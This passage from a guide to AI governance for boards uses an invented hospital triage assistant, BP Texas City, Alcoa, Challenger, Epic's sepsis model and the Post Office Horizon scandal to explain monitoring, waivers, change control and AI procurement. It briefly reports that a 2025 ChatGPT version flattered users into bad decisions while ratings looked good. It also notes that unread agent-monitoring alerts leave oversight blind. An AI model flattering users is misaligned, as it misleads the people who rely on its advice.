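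In each of these places, a release goes ahead if the authorities say nothing. A developer that signed the European code sends its safety report to the EU's AI Office around the time of release and does not have to wait for an answer. In California, a developer publishes its report on or before the day it releases the model and needs nobody's approval. A board that wants the stricter rule has to adopt it itself, by resolving that the company will not release a major new model until the committee has approved it in writing.

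## Watching the system after approval

Suppose the hospital group's engineers fix the two failures, version 4.1 passes the repeated test in June, and the board committee signs the approval. On 1 July the assistant begins sorting real messages. From then on the test result slowly goes out of date, because experienced nurses leave, engineers make small improvements and patients find new ways to describe their symptoms. The board has to hear about problems early enough to act on them, but not so often that directors stop reading. (The hospital group and its figures are still invented.)

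The board can settle who reports what before the launch:

| When | Who tells whom | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Any member of staff tells the duty manager | The assistant is behaving strangely. The duty manager may switch it off. |
| Within 24 hours | The head of the clinic phones the chief executive | The assistant missed an emergency: who suffered, why, and what the clinic has done about it |
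| Every week | The engineers tell the medical director | False alarms, overdue fixes, and urgent messages that waited more than 15 minutes |
| Every month | The audit team tells the medical director and the committee's chair | Missed emergencies, and every waiver in force |
| Every quarter | The audit team tells the board | One page of figures, each with a trigger value |

The board should set a trigger value and an action for each figure on the page before it sees the first results, as it did with the pass mark. Otherwise, if the page shows 14 overdue fixes, directors will have no agreed limit to judge that number against and may accept it as normal.

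### Warnings and harm

Safety specialists distinguish between lagging indicators, which count past failures such as missed emergencies, and leading indicators, which measure the state of the precautions. Leading indicators include overdue fixes, waivers in force and alarms that nobody has reviewed.

Counting failures works well when a harm is fairly common. The hospital group can expect about three missed emergencies a quarter, so it would notice within months if the number tripled. But the count for a rare disaster stays at zero until the disaster happens, so leaders have to rely on warning signs. Suppose an AI developer's monitoring software flags 2,000 suspicious actions by its AI agents each week, and staff have time to review 300. Even if all 300 are harmless, the 1,700 unread alerts are a sign that the monitoring would probably miss something serious.

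Leading indicators depend on a theory about what leads to harm, which may be wrong. They are also easy to improve without making the system safer, because an engineer can clear an overdue fix by marking it as done. The COMAH Competent Authorities' *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool*, a guide for British inspectors of hazardous sites, calls for senior leaders to pick completed actions at random and check that they worked. A director could do this in half an hour by picking two completed fixes and asking a nurse whether anything had changed.

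### What BP measured at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid flowed out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine how it managed safety at its five American refineries. The panel published its report in 2007.

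The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its managers took its improved injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. But explosions are so rare that they hardly affect injury rates in a normal year, so the rates mostly measured personal safety.

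In July 2004 the Texas City refinery told a visiting chief executive from BP's refining business that its injury rate was its "best ever", but other safety figures were getting worse. The refinery recorded 399 leaks and similar escapes of material in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the refinery completed 95% of its process safety actions in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the completion rate had fallen since 2003, when the company removed it from the bonus formula.

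On 15 March 2005, the safety plan for BP's Texas City refinery included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The explosion happened six days after that. BP's executives had considered stepping in at Texas City, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that improved injury rates were the reason they didn't.

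BP had better indicators available. In 2003 its safety staff told a board committee that they would track leaks and overdue inspections, but the company's annual safety report for 2005 still concentrated on injuries and environmental figures. As reports moved up the company, staff combined the figures for separate refineries, so a good average could hide poor results at one of them. Reports to the directors also left out three major accidents at Texas City.

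Even the better indicators were hard to interpret. In 2005 BP's Toledo refinery reported 1,804 overdue inspections and its Carson refinery 444, but Toledo counted single measuring points on its pipes while Carson counted whole piping systems. The Cherry Point refinery reported almost none, yet the Baker Panel's consultants found numerous overdue pipe inspections there. At Texas City the reported backlog fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, although the early figures are incomplete. Leaks increased as the reported backlog fell, so an executive who followed only the backlog might have felt wrongly reassured.

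The 607 leaks showed that the equipment was failing to hold flammable material more and more often. That was a good enough reason to spend money, even though nobody can tell from the leaks how likely an explosion was in any given year. At an AI company, good user ratings could hide a serious problem, as BP's injury rate did. Ratings are easy to collect and worth improving, but in April 2025 they looked good for a version of ChatGPT that flattered people into bad decisions.

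### What O'Neill did at Alcoa

Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium maker Alcoa in 1987, also watched an injury rate, with much better results. He wanted nobody to be hurt at work, and he measured progress by the yearly number of injuries per 100 full-time workers that kept someone away from work the next day. When he arrived, the rate was 1.86, compared with an American average of 5.0, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013).

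In Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012), Bill O'Rourke, a former head of safety at Alcoa, recalls that the company already had a safety policy and a training programme, but neither had improved safety much. O'Neill added a rule that if anyone was hurt badly enough to miss the next day's work, the plant manager had to tell him within 24 hours who it was, why it had happened and what the plant had done about it. The safety manager could not make the call instead. ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001) reports that O'Neill also gave workers his home telephone number and told them to ring if their managers did not fix a hazard.

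Alcoa's auditors checked safety as well as the accounts. A manager who failed an audit had to explain the failure to the board. O'Rourke says that a manager who failed a second time was replaced, and the successor had to explain that failure.

The rate fell to 0.14 by February 2001, shortly after O'Neill left. The National Safety Council gives 0.23 for his time there, probably because it stopped counting earlier. By September 2013 the rate was 0.082. Companies can lower such a rate by giving injured people light duties, and O'Neill complained that hospitals put nurses with bad backs at a desk. But O'Rourke says the average injured worker missed nearly five days in 1987 and less than two by 2012. If managers had simply hidden the minor injuries, the average would probably have gone up.

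These figures are good evidence about common injuries. A company with 100,000 workers and a rate of 1.86 has about 1,860 such injuries a year, so its managers can soon see whether a change has helped. But the rate reveals little about the risk of rare disasters, and it doesn't even track deaths closely. Alcoa reported that its rate fell below 0.1 for the first time in 2004, when two employees and a contractor died. Alcoa's *Fatal Incident at Alumar* (2025) announced the death of a maintenance worker at one of its smelters.

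O'Neill went further in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017), where he called workplace safety a leading indicator of whether an organisation does everything well. Texas City is a strong counterexample. He could fairly reply that BP's managers wanted a better number, whereas he wanted to know why each person had been hurt. A leader of an AI project would do better to copy his telephone rule than his indicator. The hospital's chief executive would get about one call a month, and each clinic head would have to find out what went wrong before calling.

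A goal of zero can also encourage people to hide failures. According to Swingle Collins's company blog, a carbon monoxide leak poisoned 150 workers at an Alcoa plant in Mexico, and the executive in charge never reported it. O'Neill heard about it from a nun at a shareholders' meeting. The blog is a weak source for the details, but the danger is real enough that a leader should ask what happens to people who report bad news.

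### Why waivers pile up

Under the hospital's requirement, only the medical director can grant a waiver, for up to 30 days. Suppose half the emergency doctors are on holiday in August, and the audit team cannot complete its monthly check on time. The medical director signs a waiver. In September the web team needs another because the page that tells patients not to send photographs has stopped working. By December ten waivers are in force, and four are on their third renewal.

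Each waiver probably made sense. Refusing one delays work that somebody is waiting for, and granting one usually has no visible consequence. When 30 days pass without harm, renewal looks safer than the original decision did. The medical director also considers waivers one at a time. If each has a 2% chance of seriously harming a patient in a given month, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten waivers does so that month is 18%.

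A few rules can slow the buildup of waivers. The person who asks for a waiver must say who will fix the problem and by what date. The medical director may renew the waiver once, and after that only the board committee can. When five waivers are in force, the medical director may not grant another until one has ended, except for an urgent repair that protects patients. If the committee keeps renewing the same waiver, it should either pay for the fix or openly change the requirement.

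Some organisations depart from their requirements without granting a waiver. At BP's Whiting refinery, the Baker Panel's consultants found no established way to authorise a late inspection. Inspections were late without anyone having to decide whether to accept the risk. The hospital should treat an overdue safety fix like a request for a waiver and require somebody with authority to sign for it.

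### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of its booster rockets. The engineers who designed the joints had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but it had done so on and off since the shuttle's second flight.

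| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas had eaten about 1.3 millimetres into one ring | The joint had not leaked |
| 10th, February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with deeper damage |
| 15th, January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, there was soot behind two main rings | Each joint had a second ring as a back-up |
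| 17th, April 1985 | Gas had burned through a main ring and damaged its back-up | NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, led by William Rogers, reported in 1986 that the manager of NASA's booster programme had waived this constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. The most senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

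In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules. After each flight they analysed the damage, found reasons to consider it acceptable and recorded their decision. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. Someone who had seen only the original design and the damage from April 1985 would have been alarmed, but the engineers and managers had come to accept more damage a little at a time.

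The main criticism of Vaughan is that she makes the disaster look too much like an honest mistake. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, argued that she mistook the use of power for culture. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had not come to see the deviance as normal. Six months earlier, he had warned in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe.

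Vaughan's account better explains the years of accepted damage, while Perrow's better explains the night before the Challenger launch. The two accounts call for different precautions. To avoid gradually accepting worse results, the hospital's audit team can compare each result with the original requirement rather than with last quarter's figures, and give directors a single list of every exception since the system went live. These steps would not have helped Boisjoly, who needed a way to reach someone more senior than the managers who overruled him.

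Like the O-ring failure, the Texas City explosion followed repeated warning signs. In the five years before the explosion, operators overfilled the same tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. They did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it.

### Which changes reopen the approval

The committee's approval covers only version 4.1, for adults who write in English. Testing every change in full would be impractical, so the committee should decide beforehand which ones need what:

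| Change | What must happen first |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, or further training | The audit team repeats the whole test, and the committee approves the result. |
| New written instructions to the model, or a new alert setting | The audit team runs a shorter test and decides whether a full one is necessary. |
| A new tool or power, such as replying to patients or booking appointments | The board repeats all five steps of writing the requirement, because the assistant could now cause different harm. |
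| New users, such as children or people who write in Polish | The audit team tests the assistant on their messages, and the committee approves it for them. |
| A change around the assistant, such as a shorter message box or fewer nurses | The audit team decides in writing whether the old test still applies. |
| An urgent security repair | The medical director signs a waiver, and the audit team tests the repair within a week. |
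| A new colour or typeface on the web page | The engineers record it. |

People usually remember to test a new model but are more likely to overlook a change that looks small or has nothing to do with software. The OECD advises chemical companies to control temporary changes, and changes of staff, ownership and procedures, as carefully as changes of equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not properly assessed how reorganisations affected safety at its Texas City refinery. Consultants who studied the refinery shortly before the explosion there said they had never seen so many changes of leadership in such a short time.

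Small changes also add up. If the engineers adjust the model's instructions every fortnight, each adjustment may be too small to justify testing the assistant on 2,600 emergencies, but together they could make it quite different within months. The committee can require a full test after every five minor changes. It can also require one every year even if the assistant stays the same, because the patients who use it will change.

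The strongest objection to all this is that it delays improvements, including ones that would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration partly addresses this for AI medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application. The hospital's engineers could ask the committee for the same arrangement. It works for changes they can foresee, such as monthly adjustments to the alert setting within an agreed range, but not for a new model whose behaviour nobody knows yet.

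### Whether staff speak up

Most of these figures depend on people reporting problems, and many people probably don't. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) found that 85% of the 40 employees interviewed said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The sample is small and mostly from offices, but the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery suggests that people also stay silent when lives are at risk. The same vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were missing from every BP database, and the company investigated only two as safety incidents. The refinery's plan for 2005 said staff were not reporting everything "in fear of consequences".

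BP's Texas City refinery had a policy called "Just Culture". The OECD uses that term for a workplace that does not normally punish people who admit honest mistakes but still punishes gross negligence. BP's policy also distinguished genuine mistakes from wilful ones. But the head of the refinery introduced it along with more frequent punishment, to create a "culture of discipline". Even with this policy in place, workers told the consultants that investigators were too quick to blame the operator.

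The number of reports is hard to interpret because staff may be afraid to report problems. Amy Edmondson compared hospital wards in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) and found that better-led wards recorded more medication errors. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to report them. If reports from the hospital's night shift fall from 19 a quarter to two, the assistant may have improved, or the nurses may have given up on reporting. A board that rewards managers for fewer reports will probably get fewer, whether or not the assistant has improved.

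People also stop reporting problems when nothing is done about their reports. At the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only a third of the actions arising from its process safety investigations. The hospital could promise a written reply to every report within 30 days, even when the answer is no. An engineer who disagrees with a release should be able to send the committee a written objection that nobody may edit. For the next year, the engineer's manager should need the committee's agreement to dismiss or move them. Staff should also be able to report anonymously, as California already requires large AI developers to allow, although anonymous reports are harder to follow up.

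Leaders can also visit staff and ask them questions directly. In *Leadership matters*, Hynds, Chambers and Prout (2021) describe practices they have seen at British chemical and offshore companies. Some companies require managers to spend a set amount of time at the plant, not counting meetings. In others, a leader spends an hour a year with each person two levels below, without the manager in between. Some hold informal, off-the-record discussions over food. These examples come from experience, and Hynds and colleagues do not measure whether accidents fell. They also warn against treating the hours as a target, because a manager can easily spend an hour at the plant and learn nothing.

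The hospital's chief executive could use her hour with an engineer to ask which recent change worried him most, and what he would fix first if nobody minded the delay. If he mentions a problem that has never appeared in a report, she has learned about both the problem and a gap in the reporting.

### A quarterly page for the board

The page below covers October to December. Its triggers allow for chance. An assistant that averages one missed emergency a month, the most allowed, will reach the quarterly trigger of seven misses in about 1 in 30 quarters. One that averages two a month would reach it in about 4 in 10 quarters, and the separate trigger of four misses in a month would catch some of the rest.

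In this example, all the figures for harm are below their triggers. The two figures marked with an asterisk have reached their triggers, and both concern staff reports.

| Indicator | This quarter | Trigger | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm and failures** | | | |
| Missed emergencies, worst month | 2 | 4 | The duty manager sends every message to nurses until the board has met. |
| Missed emergencies, whole quarter | 4 | 7 | The committee meets within a week, and the audit team repeats the full test. |
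| Missed emergencies among patients who write poor English | 1 | 3 | The group stops using the assistant for these patients until it passes a new test. |
| False alarms | 4.6% of ordinary messages | More than 5% | The engineers bring the committee a solution within 30 days. |
| **Warnings** | | | |
| Urgent messages that waited more than 15 minutes | 210 | 300 | The medical director adds a nurse to the shifts concerned. |
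| Overdue safety fixes | 6 | 10, or any fix 60 days late | The engineers stop all other work on the assistant. |
| Waivers in force | 3 | 5 | The medical director grants no more until one ends, except for urgent repairs. |
| Minor changes since the last full test | 4 | 5 | The audit team repeats the full test before the next change. |
| Problems reported by night staff | 2* (19 last quarter) | Fewer than 5 | Two directors visit the night shift without its managers and ask why. |
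| Written objections unanswered after 30 days | 1* | 1 | The person who objected presents the case to the committee, and the engineers make no further changes until it has replied. |

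## Setting requirements for AI systems bought from others

Almost every figure on the hospital board's quarterly page depends on logs, version numbers and notice of changes. Leaders can order their own engineers to provide these, but most leaders buy their AI systems and get only what the contract promises. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), guidance for American company directors, says that the most common uses of AI, such as customer support and marketing, mostly rely on outside suppliers' products. It warns that an ordinary purchasing process may accept a supplier's accuracy claims without making sure the buyer can check them. In the survey it reports, only 21% of boards had audited where their company was already using AI.

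A buyer has the most power before signing, because the supplier still wants the sale. Most of the work therefore belongs at the start.

### Write the limits before the demonstration

Suppose a city's social services department wants software that listens to social workers' visits to families and drafts the notes. At the demonstration, two actors talk for ten minutes and the tool produces a tidy page within seconds. The speed and the prose impress the director. But a fast, well-written draft would not help a child who said that his stepfather hits him if the draft left that out.

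Before she meets any supplier, the director should write down what the tool is for, what it is not for, and what errors she will tolerate. The tool may draft notes of home visits, but it may not recommend whether to take a child into care. It may omit at most one in 200 statements that somebody is in danger, and the social worker must correct and sign each draft before it goes on file. If the director writes these requirements after a supplier's demonstration, she will probably base them on whatever the product did well.

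She then sends every supplier the same questions:

- Which version did you test, on whose conversations, and when?
- What did you count as an error, and who decided?
- How many errors did you find, and out of how many cases?
- Which accents, languages and kinds of household did worst?
- Which customer has stopped using the product, and may we ring them?

The definition of an error explains much of the gap between a supplier's claims and a hospital's results in one of the best-documented purchases of a predictive system.

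### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat them early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

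*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, which the researchers called substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported.

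Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, with an alert score in Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Only 7% of all sepsis cases were ones that the model caught and doctors had missed.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low alert score, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that each hospital has to tune the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That appears to be the same 7%, given as a number of patients. A hospital's leaders could reasonably ask whether 183 patients justify nearly 7,000 alerts. But tuning the alert score would not have improved the AUC, which covers every possible alert score. A higher score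 would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed patients.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so an alert that follows the order may give them no new information.

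A hospital could have exposed both problems with a requirement like this one:

> The tool must flag at least 60% of the adults admitted here in the past year who developed sepsis, as defined by our own doctors, and it must flag them before anyone had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. At least one in eight of the patients it flags must have sepsis.

The first sentence rules out billing codes and doesn't count alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted. The model would have failed this requirement at Michigan, where it caught only a third of sepsis patients even when late alerts counted. A hospital that already used Epic's records could have had the model score patients for a few months without alerting staff, then decided whether to turn the alerts on.

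### What changed after 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version learns from each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, whereas the first applied the same fixed formula everywhere. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three hospital sites.

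This time an independent test gave roughly the same result. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in the background. The new version performed better at every site and every alert score.

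It still raised many false alarms. With the alert score set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients at each site had sepsis. That score ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. During a patient's first hour, the new version gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis in that hour but had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there rather than 60%. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The study did not measure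 whether fewer patients died.

Hospital practice has changed less than the product. All four health systems trained the new version on their own past patients before using it, and Wong and colleagues advise others to test it locally and suppress repeated alerts. But they say that health systems commonly install such tools without running their own tests. In August 2025, four years after a leading medical journal published the Michigan results, Epic told them that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original. Many leaders had evidently not asked which version they were running.

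### The trial and the contract

The city's director can copy the silent test. For three months, with families' consent, the tool drafts notes of real visits, but social workers still write their own and nobody relies on the drafts. A retired social worker with no stake in the purchase then listens to the recordings and counts the dangers each set of notes left out, which also shows how often tired social workers miss them.

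A good trial only describes the version the city tried. The contract has to keep the evidence up to date:

| Term | What the supplier promises | What the city can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates | 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its instructions. The old version stays available until the city has tested the new one. Urgent security repairs may go in at once, with notice the same day. | Repeat the test before social workers use the new version |
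| Access to logs | The city can download each recording, draft and version number, even after the contract ends. The supplier may not use them to train models. | Find out what happened when a family disputes a note |
| Incident notice | News within two days of any serious error, including one at another customer | Search its own files for the same error |
| Right to suspend | The city may stop using the tool at once without proving a fault, and pays nothing while it is off. | Protect families first and argue with the supplier later |
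| Right to share | The city may give its test results to other buyers and to regulators. | Warn others, and learn from their tests |

The supplier may be unable to keep some of these promises because it has often built its product on another company's model. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) describes most businesses as being in a "squeezed middle" between the vendors they depend on and their own customers. The director should therefore ask whether the supplier's own contract lets it keep a fixed version of the underlying model, because 30 days' notice is of little use if it doesn't.

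A large supplier may also refuse to change its standard terms for one city. The director can negotiate jointly with other cities or choose a smaller supplier. If she cannot get notice of updates, she can have someone run the same 50 recordings through the tool every Monday and compare the drafts with the previous week's. This will catch a large change but may miss a subtle one.

The right to suspend the tool is useless if nobody can work without it. Wong and colleagues would have gotten a cleaner comparison by running both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off. The city can avoid this dependence by having social workers write their own notes for one week in every two months. This takes time, and staff will complain, but it keeps them in practice, and the director can see how many extra hours she would need to find if she had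 to switch the tool off.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office relied for years on a supplier's software without its leaders ever having it properly checked, and it used the results to prosecute people. The government-owned company runs many of its branches through self-employed sub-postmasters, whose contracts made them responsible for losses. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. When a branch held less cash than Horizon had calculated, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster and often accused them of theft or false accounting.

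Courts convicted about 1,000 people over 16 years, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, saw "a real possibility" of a causal connection between Horizon and 13 suicides. In 2019 a group of 555 sub-postmasters proved in the High Court that Horizon had caused unexplained shortfalls. More than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion in compensation by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

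Horizon was conventional software, so it was easier to check than an AI model would be.

Williams published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covers the harm to victims and their compensation, but he also concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew the original system could make errors. The other five volumes will cover the history of Horizon and who was at fault. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July 2026 that these volumes were still some months away and that he was sending warning letters to those he planned to criticise. The account below of who discouraged questions therefore rests on documents and testimony, and he may judge some of these people differently.

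One warning may have come before the Post Office accepted Horizon. At a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023), the Inquiry's barrister said that in 1999 the auditors Ernst & Young had serious concerns about the integrity of Horizon's data and felt unable to give an unqualified opinion on the Post Office's accounts. He was putting this to a witness who had worked on the audit and could not remember it, so it is not a finding.

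By 2010 journalists were asking about Horizon, and the managing director wanted a paper on the allegations. Rod Ismay, who ran the accounting department that pursued the shortfalls, wrote in *Horizon — Response to Challenges Regarding Systems Integrity* (2010) that the missing money was "due to theft in the branch" and that Horizon was robust. He had collected assurances from other departments without testing them. He called his paper objective, but later agreed at the inquiry that it was a "paper exercise", according to Post Office Scandal's *Rod Ismay*, a journalist's account. Sandlin and colleagues use the term "circular governance" for cases where the people under scrutiny set the terms of the scrutiny.

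Much of Ismay's evidence was about reputation, including favourable press, a consultancy's praise for the architecture of Horizon's replacement, and the Post Office's high success rate in court. The success rate proved very little, because the courts also relied on Horizon's figures. Ismay also wrote that the system had no "backdoors" and that every entry therefore came from the branch, but the High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely.

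A director with no technical training could have asked:

- Has anyone outside a branch ever changed its accounts? May I see the list?
- How many other branches have reported shortfalls they cannot explain? (The Post Office told sub-postmasters who rang for help that they were the only ones.)
- Which faults does Fujitsu know about, and which branches did each one affect?
- What evidence would persuade us that the sub-postmaster was right and Horizon was wrong?
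- Who has checked this, apart from Fujitsu and us?

The last question did come up in 2010, when executives discussed a review with outside verification. Computer Weekly's *‘Angry’ lawyer warned against Post Office computer investigation in 2010 email* describes the response of Rob Wilson, the head of criminal law at Royal Mail, who was responsible for the prosecutions. Wilson wrote that an investigation was imperative if there were doubts about Horizon's integrity, but then argued against one because the Post Office would have to disclose it to defendants, could not properly continue prosecuting in the meantime, and would get bad publicity. He told the inquiry that he had been angry at being left out of the discussion and had overreacted.

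Ismay gave the same warning in his paper and added that a review would raise questions about people already in prison. Both concerns were strong reasons to hold a review. The Independent reported that when Williams asked Ismay whether the managing director had wanted material to "bat away criticisms", he said he thought his boss wanted a balanced view.

The Post Office also relied on its supplier for expert evidence. Gareth Jenkins, Fujitsu's chief architect for Horizon, gave evidence in prosecutions until 2013, when a lawyer advised that he had known of errors and failed to disclose them. Prosecutions based on Horizon then stopped. The Post Office could not find an independent expert to say that Horizon was reliable. In 2016 its chairman was still saying that replacing the system would carry "considerable risk".

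Wilson and Ismay were advising on a test that could have discredited their own work. The city's director can avoid this by deciding beforehand what will trigger an outside check. For example, if three families in a quarter say that the tool invented something, an expert whom neither the supplier nor the department's lawyers chose will examine the logs. Nobody may cancel the check on the grounds that the result might have to be disclosed in court. She can also forbid staff to use the tool's notes as evidence against anyone until a person has checked the recording, because a mother who denies saying she hit her son should not have to prove that the software was wrong.

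### What EU law requires of deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI systems. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients. A tool that only drafts notes may fall outside the category, but one that scored families for benefits would not. The deployer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
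- assign competent, trained people to oversee it, with the authority to act;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
- monitor the system and, if it may present a serious risk, stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
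- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when a system in one of the listed uses helps to make decisions about them.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most of these systems, and may not use one that should be in the EU's database but isn't.

Under the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a company that bought a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep using it for years without most of these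 duties.

Article 26 leaves gaps that a contract has to fill. The deployer has to keep logs only if it controls them, so it may have none if the supplier holds them all. It must also stop using a risky system, but the law doesn't provide another way to do the work. Article 26 also doesn't require the deployer to test the system on its own cases before using it. A hospital could have followed Epic's instructions and still missed two-thirds of its sepsis patients.

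A buyer can also become the provider, with much heavier duties, if it puts a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk use that the supplier didn't intend, such as ranking benefit claims. A manager could do this just by writing a paragraph of instructions, so the leader should require approval for any new use of a tool the organisation already has.

### Buying without technical staff

A town with 12 social workers has too few cases to run the city's trial. Its social workers might hear 75 statements about danger in a year, but the trial would need about 600, with none missed, to support a limit of one miss in 200. Eight such towns could pool their cases and pay one university department to run the trial. Each town would need a contract that lets it share the results.

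A shared test is less informative about each town than about the group. The four health systems that tested Epic's new model needed very different alert scores, and a town where many families speak Somali may get worse results than its neighbours. Each town should therefore also try the tool on a few dozen of its own cases, which is too few to prove the tool is safe but often enough to reveal a serious problem.

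The town could also look for a supplier certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage AI. To be certified, a supplier needs policies, named people in charge, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way of correcting problems. An outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the supplier follows its own procedures.

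The certificate is some evidence that the supplier could keep promises about updates and incidents, because a certified supplier must have procedures for managing changes and problems. It doesn't show how often the product makes mistakes, since the auditor checks how the supplier manages its work and doesn't run the tool on families' conversations. The certificate may cover only one office or product line, and the supplier chooses and pays the auditor. The town should ask for the certificate's scope and expiry date, and for a list of the standard's controls that the supplier left out.

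Ismay used a similar standard to defend Horizon, writing that the Post Office managed the system's security in accordance with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, with regular independent audits. That may well have been true, but ISO/IEC 27001 concerns how an organisation protects its information, and an organisation can do that well while its software gets the accounts wrong.

The town can also decline all or part of the tool. It should do so if a serious mistake would probably go unnoticed, if the person harmed would have no way to challenge it, or if the supplier refuses both logs and a right to suspend the tool. The downside is that social workers who spend their evenings typing have less time for families. The town might let the tool write up staff meetings, where everyone present can spot a mistake the next morning, and reconsider using it for home visits once its neighbours have published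 their test.

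## How safety requirements held at AI developers

A town can reject an AI tool it can't check, but anyone who uses AI still relies on developers to follow their own rules. Developers have broken some of those rules and kept others even when that meant a considerable sacrifice. This section compares cases by what was required, who knew the requirement was at risk, who could stop the work, and what happened. The two oldest cases involve self-driving cars, which were being tested in public years before chatbots became popular.

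### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber banned the operator behind the wheel from using a phone and required her to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but she was looking at her phone.

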